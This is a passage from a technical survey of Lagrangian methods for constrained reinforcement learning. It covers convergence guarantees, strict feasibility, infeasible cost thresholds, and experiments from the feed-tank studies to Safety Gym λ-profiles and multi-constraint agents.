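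1. the step sizes of each add up to infinity, so that neither gets stuck early
2. the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so that noise averages out
3. the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's goes to zero.

Step sizes of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for λ satisfy all three. After 10,000 updates, λ's steps are about 40 times smaller than the policy's.

Under these conditions and standard ones on noise and stability, the policy and λ converge to a fixed point. That point may not be feasible, so to prove feasibility Tessler and colleagues also assume that every local minimum of the expected cost meets the threshold. Without this assumption, the policy can get stuck where the cost is above the threshold but no small change reduces it, and raising λ does not help. They do not claim that the fixed point has the highest feasible value, since that would require assumptions such as convexity,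 which do not hold in practice.

When the policy learns from a discounted cost but the constraint limits something else, such as average torque, the theory also requires the assumption that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original constraint. For a robot, applying no torque minimizes both the discounted cost and the average torque, so the assumption is plausible in that case if learning can reach that policy.

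The proof also assumes that the policy has one limit for each λ. In the three-action example, the optimal policy jumps from risky to safe at λ = 5, where infinitely many policies are optimal. Shrinking steps make λ converge to 5, but an agent that always takes the best action keeps switching between safe and risky, however small the changes in λ become.

Convergence in the limit also gives no bound on how long convergence takes. If each violation is 0.1, λ needs about 3 × 10²¹ updates to rise from 0 to 5 with steps of 1/k, but only 83 with steps of 10/k, and both schedules satisfy the conditions. Ding and colleagues object more generally that a limit theorem permits both arbitrarily slow convergence and overshoot at any finite time. They add that methods with two speeds are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune.

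### Guarantees for mixtures

Theorems with explicit rates mostly concern the average over training. For such a guarantee to apply, the agent has to follow a mixture of the policies from all rounds. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) proves such a bound for discounted problems with one constraint, assuming a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. Let f be the error of the learning algorithm and of its cost estimates. With high probability, the mixture's value is within 4f of the optimum, and the mixture misses the constraint threshold by at most 6f.

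Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, so that totals can reach 100, and the safest policy's total cost is 10 below the threshold. For f = 1, the theorem then requires four million rounds, and the user has to store a policy from each. These are worst-case settings, and a real task may need far fewer rounds.

A user who cannot accept any violation can run the same algorithm with the threshold tightened by 4f. The mixture then meets the original threshold but can lose more value. In the same example with f = 1, the bound on this loss is 160, which is uninformative because totals are at most 100. With f = 0.1, the bound is 16. For a finite table of states, the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² compared with the relaxed version, where ζ is the amount by which the safest policy beats the threshold. In this example, that factor is 100.

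A more serious problem than storage is that the guarantee holds only in expectation over the policy drawn from the mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, and add that any one drawn policy may violate the constraints badly. They note that practitioners usually deploy the final policy instead and give up the guarantee.

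Averaging learning curves over several runs can also hide oscillation during development. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a walker with a height limit, the averaged curve looked stable, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

### Why plain updates circle the solution

A last-iterate guarantee covers the single policy held when training stops. Such a policy must randomise with the right probabilities, so suppose the agent in the three-action example takes the risky action with probability p and the safe one otherwise, and adjusts p gradually. Its Lagrangian is

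L = 0.5 − 0.2(p − 0.5)(λ − 5).

The agent raises p while λ is below 5, and dual ascent raises λ while p is above 0.5. Each variable's update therefore depends on the other's current value, and the pair (p, λ) moves around the solution (0.5, 5) instead of towards it. If both updates use a step size of 1, the distance from the solution grows by 2% per update until p reaches 0 or 1.

Moskovitz and colleagues remove the circling with optimistic updates. Each side replaces the current slope with a guess at the next one, calculated as twice the current slope minus the previous one. In the example, with the same step size, the distance now shrinks by about 2% per update, and 216 updates reduce it a hundredfold. Changing only the multiplier's rule would let the agent keep a standard learning algorithm, but Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic side is not enough in some problems. Their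 lemma does not cover other changes to the multiplier's rule, such as PID control. Their convergence proof uses exact slopes and occupancy measures, so it does not directly cover the neural networks in their experiments. The optimistic method of Ding and colleagues updates the policy itself, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, though the factor depends on the problem.

The other remedy of Ding and colleagues is regularisation. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, each multiplied by a small number τ. One rewards randomness in the policy, measured by its entropy, so that the best policy at each λ is unique and changes smoothly with λ. The other is λ²/2, which pulls λ towards 0:

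new λ = (1 − ητ)λ + η(ρ − ω), kept between 0 and a cap.

The pull leaves the risk above the threshold whenever λ settles at a positive value, because ρ − ω = τλ at the point where λ stops moving. In the three-action example with τ = 0.001, the method settles on taking the risky action with probability 0.525, for a risk of 0.105. With τ = 0.01, the risk would be about 0.15. Lowering the threshold in advance corrects this. At τ = 0.001, a threshold of 0.095 gives a risk of 0.1 and a value of 0.5. Ding and colleagues note that tightening the constraint this way lets both of their methods avoid violations in the last iterate.

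A small τ reduces the error but makes the policy very sensitive to λ. At τ = 0.001, the best policy takes the risky action 88% of the time at λ = 4.99 and 12% at λ = 5.01. If the agent computes its best policy exactly before every update, λ settles only if η is below about 0.2. At η = 0.1, λ takes about 500 updates to climb from 0, and the policy runs at twice the permitted risk for all but the last few.

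### Last-iterate results from 2026

In the augmented Lagrangian method, Lu and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on violation with strength β, which also breaks the tie between policies. For β = 100 in the three-action example, the best policy in the first round, at λ = 0, has a risk of 0.15. The update then moves λ halfway to 5, and over the next rounds the risk falls to 0.125, then 0.1125, approaching 0.1. This avoids the leftover error that regularisation causes. However, the penalty depends on the policy's total cost rather than being a fixed reward per step, so each round is a harder learning problem, and a very large β makes the problem badly conditioned.

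Five months later the same group returned to entropy regularisation. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) remove an assumption behind many earlier convergence rates, that an episode can start in any state. For the chemical plant, this would include states close to an explosion. They argue that λ changes little between updates, so one learning step from the previous policy is enough to stay close to the best response. After the last update, the agent trains one more policy at the final λ and deploys it. This works because the entropy term leaves only one best policy.

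The comparison below follows their paper and shows how the number of policy updates grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, as the permitted error ε in value and constraint shrinks.

| Method | Growth | Effect of halving ε | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many | One constraint; any state can be a start |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log(1/ε) | A fixed number more | As above; constants may be unbounded |
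| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many | Any state can be a start; inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per update | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times as many | First policy trained to high accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues, full inner loop | 1/ε² | 4 times as many | Inner loop |

The rates omit constants, so they do not show which method is fastest on a given task. The guarantees also require tiny step sizes. In the version with one policy step, the step size for λ is proportional to ε^2.5. If the constant were 1, an error of 0.01 would require a step size of 0.00001, and λ would need five million updates to get from 0 to 5 in the three-action example. Training can therefore go through a very long unsafe phase even with a guarantee for the last policy.

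These rates assume that the agent can compute the value and cost of its current policy exactly. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) study an agent that must explore and learn them from episodes. For a finite table of states, they reduce the number of episodes needed from the order of 1/ε¹⁴ in earlier work to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error multiplies the episodes by 64 instead of 16,384. They also give what they believe are the first such guarantees for large state spaces described by a limited number of features. The constraint still holds only to within ε, and the theorem does not limit failures during training.

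### Strict feasibility

Almost all of these results assume strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, which means that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. Let such a policy have value V₀ and risk ρ₀ < ω. Its Lagrangian at λ\* is V₀ + λ\*(ω − ρ₀), which cannot exceed d(λ\*) = V\*. Hence

λ\* ≤ (V\* − V₀)/(ω − ρ₀).

For any strictly safe policy, λ\* is at most the value that policy gives up divided by its slack. The lowest such bound is the most useful. In the three-action example, the safe action gives a bound of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is exactly λ\*. In the plant, the cautious policy gives 21.25/0.04 ≈ 531 and the moderate policy gives 1.25/0.01 = 125, which again equals λ\*.

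The bound keeps λ within a known range, which the proofs need to control the size of the weighted signal. Since V\* is unknown during training, papers replace the value gap with the largest gap possible. Liu and colleagues cap λ at 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), twice the resulting bound. The cap must be larger than λ\*. If it were exactly 5 in the three-action example, λ could stay at 5, where the tie occurs, while the agent takes the risky action forever.

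If the slack is small, the cap is large and the guarantees weaken. With no slack, λ\* may not exist, as in the earlier example with value √a and risk a. But if there are finitely many states and actions, a finite λ\* exists even without slack. In the three-action example with ω = 0, λ climbs to just above 5 and stays there because the safe action meets the threshold exactly.

### Thresholds that no policy meets

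Suppose the plant's user demands ω = 0.005, although even the cautious policy has a risk of 0.01. Every policy then exceeds the threshold, so every update raises λ. With η = 100, the agent reaches the cautious policy after about 160 updates, and λ then rises by 0.5 per update indefinitely. Ending with the safest available policy is reasonable, but the user can't tell from the slowly rising λ that no policy meets the threshold, because λ also rises slowly in a feasible problem with a high λ\*. An exact weight search reports the failure after its first round.

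Tessler and colleagues keep λ below a maximum, and explain that if their assumption about local minima fails, the constraint acts only as a penalty whose weight can't exceed that maximum. A cap of 1000 is harmless in the plant, since the agent still learns the cautious policy, but a cap of 500 would leave it with the moderate policy, which has four times the risk. Caps can also cause violations in feasible problems. With a cap of 4 in the three-action example, the agent takes the risky action forever, although λ = 5 would have been enough. To rule this out, a designer must know something about the slack.

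Another response is to change the threshold. In the relaxed version of their algorithm, Liu and colleagues loosen it by 2f so that estimation errors do not make a barely feasible problem appear infeasible. The strict version tightens the threshold, which can make a feasible problem infeasible. For example, if the safest policy has a risk of 0.09, tightening ω from 0.10 to 0.08 leaves no feasible policy. Their theorem excludes this case by requiring f to be at most a sixth of the slack.

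For one constraint, a user can check feasibility by minimising risk alone, as Ding and colleagues note and as the weight search does in its first round. Doing this before dual ascent would show whether ω is attainable and how much slack there is, and the slack gives a safe cap for λ.

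## Small experiments: a grid world, a feed tank and random decision processes

The guarantees for a single constraint assume exact learning and a state that contains everything relevant. The first experiments on the weight search, from 2005 and 2006, were simulations, and in some of them neither condition held.

### A grid with two discount factors

Geibel and Wysotzki began with a 6 by 6 grid in which some cells are goals and others are error states. The agent chooses to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.21 it moves in one of the other three directions. Entering a goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. An error state ends the episode without a negative reward, so it lowers the value only by preventing the agent from reaching a goal. The discount factor is 0.9 for value, which favours short routes, and 1 for risk. The threshold ω is 0.13.

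If the three wrong directions are equally likely, an agent beside an error cell slips into it with probability 0.07 per move. Two moves along a row of error cells carry a risk of about 0.13, which is all the risk this threshold allows.

The minimum-risk policy (ξ = 0) had a mean value of 0.442 and left 11 states above the risk threshold. No policy has a lower risk from those states, so the search could only try to keep the other states from exceeding the threshold. The maximum-value policy raised the mean to 0.46 and left 13 states above the threshold. The search ended at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that also left 11 states above the threshold. At this weight, a failure counts as much as losing about 1.6 units of value.

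Geibel and Wysotzki give no mean value for the policy at ξ = 0.64, so we know only that raising the weight gains at most 0.018, the difference between the two extreme policies. If every episode reached a goal, that would mean arriving about 0.4 steps sooner. The grid illustrates the trade-off but is a weak test of how much value the search can recover.

The experiment was more informative about convergence. The unequal discount factors did not cause the oscillation that Geibel and Wysotzki expected. They attribute its absence to the shrinking learning rate. The greedy action changes only when the estimates move far enough to reverse the order of two scores, and late in training each update is too small to do this quickly.

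A policy that stabilises for this reason need not be the best one. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1995) proves that if a problem with several discount factors has a feasible policy, some optimal policy follows a fixed deterministic rule from a certain step onward. Before that step, the policy may depend on the time and choose actions at random. The theorem concerns discounted totals, so it does not directly cover the grid's undiscounted risk, but it suggests that limiting the learner to one fixed action per cell, as its representation did, may be too restrictive.

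### The feed tank

The main experiment concerns a tank that supplies a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture. The column works best with a steady supply, but the tank's inflow comes from other plants and is low at night and at weekends and high on working days. If the tank gets too full, the operator needs extra vessels, and if it gets too empty, the column has to recycle its output. Li (2008) describes this industrial problem in *Chance Constrained Process Optimization and Control under Uncertainty*.

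In Geibel and Wysotzki's version, the agent chooses one of 21 outflow levels at each of 16 steps. The tank level rises with the inflow and falls with the outflow. The agent loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between the outflow and a desired rate. A run fails if the tank level falls below a lower limit or rises above an upper one.

The risk is the probability of leaving this range at any of the 16 steps, so limiting it is stricter than limiting the probability at each step. If every step had an independent 1% chance of a violation, the risk for the whole run would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.15.

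### A fixed plan as the baseline

Geibel and Wysotzki compared their learner with a method that Pu Li and colleagues published in 2002. Li's method computes all 16 outflows before the run starts and does not change them afterwards. This is open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, in which each decision responds to new measurements.

The method assumes that the inflows are normally distributed, with known averages, variances and correlations. The tank level at any step is the initial level plus all inflows and minus all outflows so far. It is therefore normally distributed too, and the outflows shift its average without changing its spread. A solver looks for the outflows with the smallest sum of squared deviations from the desired rate, among those that keep the level within its limits with the required probability. Because this probability depends on all the steps together,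 the solver estimates it by sampling.

The learner needs none of these statistics, but it has to simulate many runs. In its closed-loop form it also observes the tank level before each decision, which is a large advantage because errors in the inflow forecast accumulate. If inflow exceeds the forecast by 0.05 units at every step, the tank holds 0.8 units more than planned after 16 steps under a fixed plan. A controller that observes the level can raise the outflow after the first few steps.

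### Results at two permitted risks

Geibel and Wysotzki compared the controllers at permitted risks of 0.2 and 0.1, using 10 learning runs and 1000 test runs for each learned policy. At both levels, the closed-loop learner kept the outflow closer to the desired rate than the fixed plan did. Because only the closed-loop learner saw the tank level, the comparison does not separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of having that information.

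To separate the two, Geibel and Wysotzki also trained an open-loop learner, which does not see the level. It did better than the fixed plan at a permitted risk of 0.2 and worse at 0.1. At 0.1, the closed-loop learner's advantage over the plan must therefore have come from seeing the level.

The open-loop learner does worse than the solver at 0.1, as expected, because it can choose only 21 outflow levels, while the solver can choose any level in between, and because its learning is approximate. Its better result at 0.2 is more surprising. Li's slides show that for a linear process with normally distributed inputs, the plans that meet the required probability form a convex set. Minimising a sum of squares over such a set has no inferior local optimum, so an exact solver should find the best fixed plan, which no open-loop learner could beat under the same model and limit. Possible reasons for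 the learner's better result include errors in the solver's sampled probabilities, a difference between the two set-ups, and chance in testing or selection.

Chance could matter because picking the feasible policy with the best value favours policies that were lucky in their tests. With 1000 test runs, a policy with a true risk of 0.11 has about a one in six chance of passing a test with a limit of 0.1. If ten learning runs each produced such a policy, the chance that at least one passed would be more than four in five. The fixed plan is not selected this way, although errors in its probability estimates can also put its true risk above the limit.

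A closed-loop baseline already existed in 2005. In *Process Optimization and Control under Chance Constraints*, Li, Wendt and colleagues describe a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, observes the result and then plans again. They cite their own 2002 papers on this approach. Because such a controller responds to the tank level, it would have been a closer match for the closed-loop learner. Geibel and Wysotzki's comparison does not show which of the two would have performed better.

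### Thresholds that only look impossible

An exact weight search minimises risk in its first round, so it detects an impossible threshold there. In an experiment, the first round shows only the lowest risk that a particular learner reached. The open-loop learner on the feed tank reached 0.021, so with a threshold of 0.02 the search would have stopped after that round.

Li's slides give the corresponding limit for a fixed plan, calculated from the inflow statistics. A plan is most likely to stay in range if it keeps the average tank level halfway between its two limits. The table gives the resulting lowest risk that a plan can reach for three values of the inflow's standard deviation and two rates at which the correlation between inflows falls with the time between them.

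| Standard deviation of the inflow | Lowest risk if correlation falls by 0.05 per step | Lowest risk if correlation falls by 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.195 | 0.146 |

Inflows that are strongly correlated over time are harder to handle, because their deviations add up instead of cancelling. At a standard deviation of 0.2, no fixed plan can keep the risk within a limit of 0.1. A controller that reacts to the tank level might still do so.

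The calculation assumes that the outflow can always move the average level to the middle. Li and colleagues point out that the highest reachable probability also depends on the restrictions on the controls. They recommend finding this probability before setting a requirement, since no plan can meet a stricter one. The first round of the weight search provides this check without a model, but it can overestimate the lowest possible risk if the agent learns poorly.

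A second version of the tank showed the effect of missing information. In this version, the concentrations of the substances in the tank also had to stay within limits. This makes the process nonlinear, because the effect of an inflow depends on how much liquid is already in the tank. If one unit of liquid with a concentration of 80% flows into a tank that holds four units at 50%, the concentration rises to 56%. If the tank holds only one unit at 50%, the concentration rises to 65%. The concentration therefore changes less in a fuller tank, but the liquid level is closer to its upper limit.

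The lowest risk that Geibel and Wysotzki reached in this version was 0.062. They expected that the agent could lower it with more information in its state. With a threshold of 0.05, the search would have stopped in the first round and reported the task as infeasible. That result would have applied to a learner with those inputs and that amount of training, but it would not have shown that the plant itself cannot run with a risk below 0.05.

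A simple example shows how much measuring the inflow can reduce risk. Suppose the inflow is either rich or lean for a whole run, with equal probability, and the controller has one operating mode suited to each. The right mode fails with probability 0.01 and the wrong one with probability 0.12. A controller that does not measure the inflow has a risk of 0.065 whichever mode it picks. One that measures it first can pick the right mode, so its risk is 0.01. At ω = 0.05, the search fails in the first round without the measurement and succeeds with it, although the plant is the same.

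The theorem that a failed first round proves infeasibility is still correct, but it requires the state to include all the information that affects future risk. Lowering ξ cannot make up for a missing measurement, because ξ = 0 already gives safety all the weight. Before giving up on a threshold, an engineer could add measurements, such as recent inflow concentrations, and repeat the first round. If the lowest risk falls, the threshold may have been attainable. If it doesn't, training may have been insufficient, so the result still doesn't prove infeasibility.

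### Four methods on random decision processes

The grid world and the feed tank are only two problems, and Geibel and his co-author chose both. In 2006, Geibel compared four methods on 20 randomly generated decision processes. Each had 2 to 50 states and 2 to 4 actions, and an action could lead to only about a quarter of the possible successor states. Rewards ranged from 0 to 5. The size of each cost was within 1 of the reward and never below 0, so actions with high rewards tended to have high costs. The discount factor was also random, but reward and cost shared the same one within each process.

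Each method has a setting that controls the trade-off between value and cost. Geibel varied this setting, estimated each resulting policy's value and its probability of exceeding a cost limit, and plotted the results as a curve.

| Method | Setting that varies | Needs a known model | Geibel's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Limit on expected cost | Yes | Best |
| Weighted sum | Weight ξ | No | Close to the linear program |
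| Cost in the state | Penalty for exceeding the limit | No | Worst |
| Recursive constraint | Cap on the constrained total | No | Acceptable, but less stable |

The recursive method comes from 1998 work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári on tasks with a required minimum gain. It caps the expected gain at a chosen level, since any surplus is irrelevant. If the agent must collect at least 10 units and the cap is 10, expected gains of 12 and 30 both count as 10, and the agent can then choose between them by reward. Geibel's test problems had maximum costs instead of minimum gains. To apply the method, he added a constant to every cost so that none was negative, and then had to find a suitable cap by trial and error. He acknowledges that the experiment therefore tested the method on a type of problem it was not designed for.

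Putting the accumulated cost into the state gave poor results, which Geibel blames on the larger number of states and the rounding of costs, both described earlier. He tried several learning strategies for this method, and none helped.

### Why the weighted sum came close

Geibel was very surprised that the weighted method, which returns only deterministic policies, performed about as well as the linear program. He attributes the small difference between the methods to how rarely randomisation occurred in the linear program's policies.

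The finding is less surprising given the theory for one constraint on expected cost. The linear program needs to randomise in at most one state, and it gains only between neighbouring corners of the frontier. Geibel adds that the linear program does better on some problems constructed by hand, and the three-action example is one of these.

His way of presenting the results also favours the weighted sum. On a plot of value against expected cost, the weighted method finds the corners, while the linear program can also reach the points between them. Drawing a line through the corners makes the two curves look the same. However, a user with a fixed threshold needs a policy at or below that cost. If the threshold lies just before a corner, the weighted method has to use the previous corner. The paper doesn't include a numerical comparison at fixed thresholds, which would have shown the resulting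 loss of value.

Geibel prints curves for only five of the 20 processes and gives no averages over all 20. He calls these five, which have between 12 and 32 states, "positively representative". The two methods were close on these five, but readers cannot tell how often or by how much they differed on the other 15.

The printed curves also concern the probability of exceeding a cost limit, not the expected cost. Geibel reports similar results for expected cost but does not show them. The linear program is optimal only for a constraint on expected cost. When the constraint is on the probability of a large total cost, the linear program and the weighted method both choose policies by a substitute criterion. Both can then miss the best feasible policy for the same reason, as in the earlier example of steady and occasional high costs, so close agreement between them does not show that either is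 near the optimum.

The discount factors affect how much planning the problems require. One of the five printed cases has a factor of 0.25, so the third step counts only about 6% as much as the first, and the first two decisions largely determine the total. In two other cases the factor is 0.95 or above, so later decisions matter much more.

Geibel's comparison does not include a method that finds the best deterministic policy, although Dolgov and Durfee (2005) had presented one for constraints on expected cost the year before, in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards*. Including it would have shown how much of any loss from the weighted method was due to avoiding randomisation and how much was due to missing deterministic policies below the frontier.

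### Converting the weight to a multiplier

Dividing the 2006 signal of Geibel, ξr + (1 − ξ)c, by a positive ξ gives r + ((1 − ξ)/ξ)c, so the equivalent multiplier is

λ = (1 − ξ)/ξ.

On the 2006 scale, weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to λ = 3, 1 and 0.25, respectively. The grid world's weight of 0.64 is on the older scale, where λ = 1/ξ ≈ 1.56. The same trade-off has a weight of about 0.39 on the 2006 scale. Using 0.64 on the 2006 scale would give λ ≈ 0.56 and penalise failure only about a third as much.

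The conversion also shows that the random problems are most sensitive to the weight near λ = 1, or ξ = 0.5. Most actions have roughly equal reward and cost, so at λ = 1 the two nearly cancel and small differences decide which action is best. Below λ = 1, the agent tends to prefer actions with high reward and high cost, and above it, actions with low reward and low cost. A search on these problems should therefore take its smallest steps around ξ = 0.5. The sensitive range could lie elsewhere in another problem, since it depends on the units and sizes of reward and cost.

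## Benchmark experiments: fixed weights against adapted weights

Geibel's random decision processes had at most 50 states, few enough for a linear program to compute the optimum for comparison. Later experiments train neural networks to control simulated robots. Nobody can compute the optimum there, so the natural comparison for an adapted weight is the best constant weight that a thorough search could find. With a single cost limit, adaptation has ended training with about as much reward as that constant, and sometimes more, after far fewer training runs. During training, however, the agent behaves less cautiously than it would under a well-chosen constant.

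### Safety Gym and its scoring

Experiments usually use Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI introduced in 2019, or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. A simulated robot moves around a flat area and earns reward for a simple task. In Goal it drives to a target, in Button it presses the right button, in Push it pushes a box to a target, and in Circle it drives around a circle without leaving a permitted zone. A separate cost signal records unsafe events, such as driving into a hazard.

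Experiments commonly limit the average cost of an episode to 25. If each step inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1, a robot that spends 25 steps of every episode inside hazards meets the limit. A robot that spends 100 steps there in one episode out of four and none in the other three also meets it. The benchmark tests whether a method can keep average cost within a set limit, so a robot can score well and still have accidents.

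Researchers score a policy by its average return and average cost at the end of training. Ray and his co-authors observed that once a policy meets the cost limit, lowering its cost further makes it no safer for the purpose at hand. Researchers therefore check each policy's cost against the limit and compare the policies that meet it by return.

In the 2019 experiments, simple Lagrangian methods performed competitively with other safe learning algorithms. But those experiments did not examine the multiplier itself, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The results did not show whether adapting λ had helped or whether any sensible constant would have done as well.

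### How a λ-profile works

Spoor and colleagues mapped how every fixed weight performs. The 2025 version of their study, which they revised under a new title in March 2026, covers the first difficulty level of the Circle, Goal, Button and Push tasks. The robot can turn and accelerate forwards or backwards. It learns with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

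For each task, agents were trained for 10 million steps at each of 25 constant values of the weight λ, with ten random seeds. Return and cost were then averaged over the last 5% of training. A λ-profile plots these two averages against λ.

The best constant on the profile is the value of λ at which the average cost meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and agents trained at λ = 1 end with an average cost of 40 and those trained at λ = 2 with 15. A straight line between the two points crosses the limit at λ = 1.6, and the return curve at that value gives the return the best constant can achieve. Spoor and colleagues call this crossing λ\*. It estimates the theoretically optimal multiplier, with some error because training is imperfect and the curves are smoothed.

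In the profiles, only constants close to λ\* give a feasible policy with a high return. Lower values break the limit, and higher values reduce the return. λ\* also varies by task. It rises from Circle to Goal to Button, which Spoor and colleagues list in order of increasing complexity, then falls for Push, which they consider the most complex of the four. A designer therefore can't infer λ\* from a task's difficulty. Some of the variation may only reflect differences in reward scale, which the experiments did not normalize across tasks.

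They also found that the trained agents lay almost on a straight line when return was plotted against cost, which helps to explain the sensitivity. If the true frontier is straight, all the policies on it have the same penalized return at a single value of λ, so a small change in λ around that value can move the cost across a wide range.

### The best constant against dual ascent

Spoor and colleagues then trained agents with dual ascent, starting from λ = 0.001 and using the same cost limit of 25. Its final return and cost matched those of the best constant λ in Circle and Goal, and it earned a higher return in Button and Push.

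They also repeated the training with cost limits between 10 and 200, using the same step size for λ throughout. In each case the cost approached the limit. A designer using a fixed weight would have to find a new one for every limit.

The gains in Button and Push are surprising because exact learning could not produce them. At λ\*, a policy that is optimal for the weighted sum and has a cost of exactly 25 earns as much return as any feasible policy can. The extra return must come from the way the agents learn. Under dual ascent, λ begins near zero, so the agent pursues reward first and later gives some of it up to get back within the cost limit. An agent under a constant λ\* faces the full penalty from the start, when it can't yet do the task and earns little reward to offset the cost. The training curves fit this explanation, since return rises more gradually under the constant weight.

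In Push, neither curve had levelled off when training ended, so part of the difference could be in learning speed. The comparison also does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of a low initial penalty. A designer could raise λ from zero to λ\* on a preset schedule, without comparing cost with the limit. If agents trained that way did as well as those trained with dual ascent, the low initial penalty would explain the advantage.

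### Time spent above the limit

A method can violate the limit for much of training and still end with a feasible policy, so Spoor and colleagues also measured violations during training. In longer experiments with six seeds, they compared dual ascent with a rule based on PID control, which responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated one. The table gives the highest return achieved with the cost within the limit, and the share of time steps above the limit after the cost first fell to it.

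| Task | Dual ascent: best return | Dual ascent: time above limit | PID rule: best return | PID rule: time above limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | None | Cost never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

Even after first reaching the cost limit, agents under dual ascent spent between a fifth and almost half of the remaining training time above it. The share for the whole of training is higher, because these figures leave out the time before the cost first came down to the limit. The PID rule helped a great deal in Circle and Push, did slightly worse in Button, and failed in Goal. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the rule, so the failure may be due to that setting rather than to PID control in general.

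They do not report the same percentages for the best constant weight. They describe training with it as more gradual and more conservative, which suggests fewer violations but doesn't show how many.

If training takes place in a simulator, constraint violations harm nobody, and a user can save the policy that performed best within the cost limit and deploy it. Spoor and colleagues suggest this, and they regard Lagrangian methods as ways to approach a good trade-off, not as inherently safe. As with the weight search, a policy chosen this way needs new test runs.

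### Several limits at once

The older evidence against fixed weights comes from tasks with several limits. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) wanted to let designers specify how video game characters behave. Their agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time.

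The researchers first tried to meet the requirements with hand-chosen penalties. For each requirement, they took seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

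When looking at the marker was the only requirement, all seven weights gave a feasible policy, because doing so hardly interferes with reaching the goal. Avoiding lava does interfere, and when both were required, most agents either broke a requirement or performed poorly. Only two combinations of weights succeeded, 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0, so the two weights had to be chosen together.

A good combination of weights may still exist even though all 343 runs failed, because seven values spread over a hundredfold range leave wide gaps and each agent trained for only 3 million steps. With several costs, it is also possible that no weights work, as in the monitoring problem with three regions. A grid search can't distinguish that case from one where the grid was too coarse.

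Adapted weights did not immediately solve the problem either. Roy and colleagues' Lagrangian agent met each of five requirements and still reached the goal when they were imposed one at a time, but with all five imposed together it learned a policy that met them and failed at the main task. It had settled into behaviour from which any move towards the goal would have broken a requirement.

Roy and colleagues had to add a sixth requirement to the method, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, which gave progress towards the goal its own multiplier. The agent could then pass through infeasible policies on the way to a better feasible one. Learning was fastest when they also applied this multiplier to the ordinary reward, which guides the agent at every step instead of only at the goal. With these changes, agents learned to meet all five original requirements and reach the goal within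 10 million steps, whereas the grid search for three requirements had used about a billion.

That comparison favours adaptation on cost, but it is not a fair test of quality, because the adaptive agents trained more than three times as long as each agent in the grid and the designers had added an extra requirement to help them. The later λ-profiles are more informative because they compare adaptation with a constant weight known to suit the task. They suggest that, under a single limit, the main drawback of a constant weight is the work of finding it.

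### A multiplier that acts after training

A more recent experiment varies λ without retraining the agent. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent whose network stays fixed once it is in use. It adapts to an unfamiliar task by taking the record of its earlier episodes as input. A separate part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the multiplier shifts the agent's choices towards cheap actions:

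new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(−λĉ).

At λ = 0, the agent follows the policy it learned in training. If one action has a predicted cost of 1 and another has a predicted cost of 0, λ = 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the first action over the second by about 0.37, and λ = 3 multiplies them by about 0.05.

Kwon and colleagues tested eight constant values of the weight λ, from 0.3 to 1000, on five kinds of training task. DarkRoom is a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot cannot sense goals or hazards until it reaches them. In HalfCheetah and Ant, a walking robot incurs a cost when it exceeds a hidden speed limit. Kwon and colleagues counted a value as usable if the agent kept more than 75% of the return it had at λ = 0.

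The largest usable fixed weight was 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. The tested values were about a factor of three apart, so the true ratio between the highest and lowest of these limits could be anywhere from 10 to 100. The method divides the cost in each environment by its standard deviation, so different cost units do not explain the variation.

In PointGoal and CarGoal, the share of episodes over budget sometimes rose as the fixed weight λ increased. In theory, with a single constraint, raising λ never raises the cost if the policy is optimal for each λ. But here λ only discourages actions whose next step looks costly, so the agent can avoid a small cost now and run into larger ones later.

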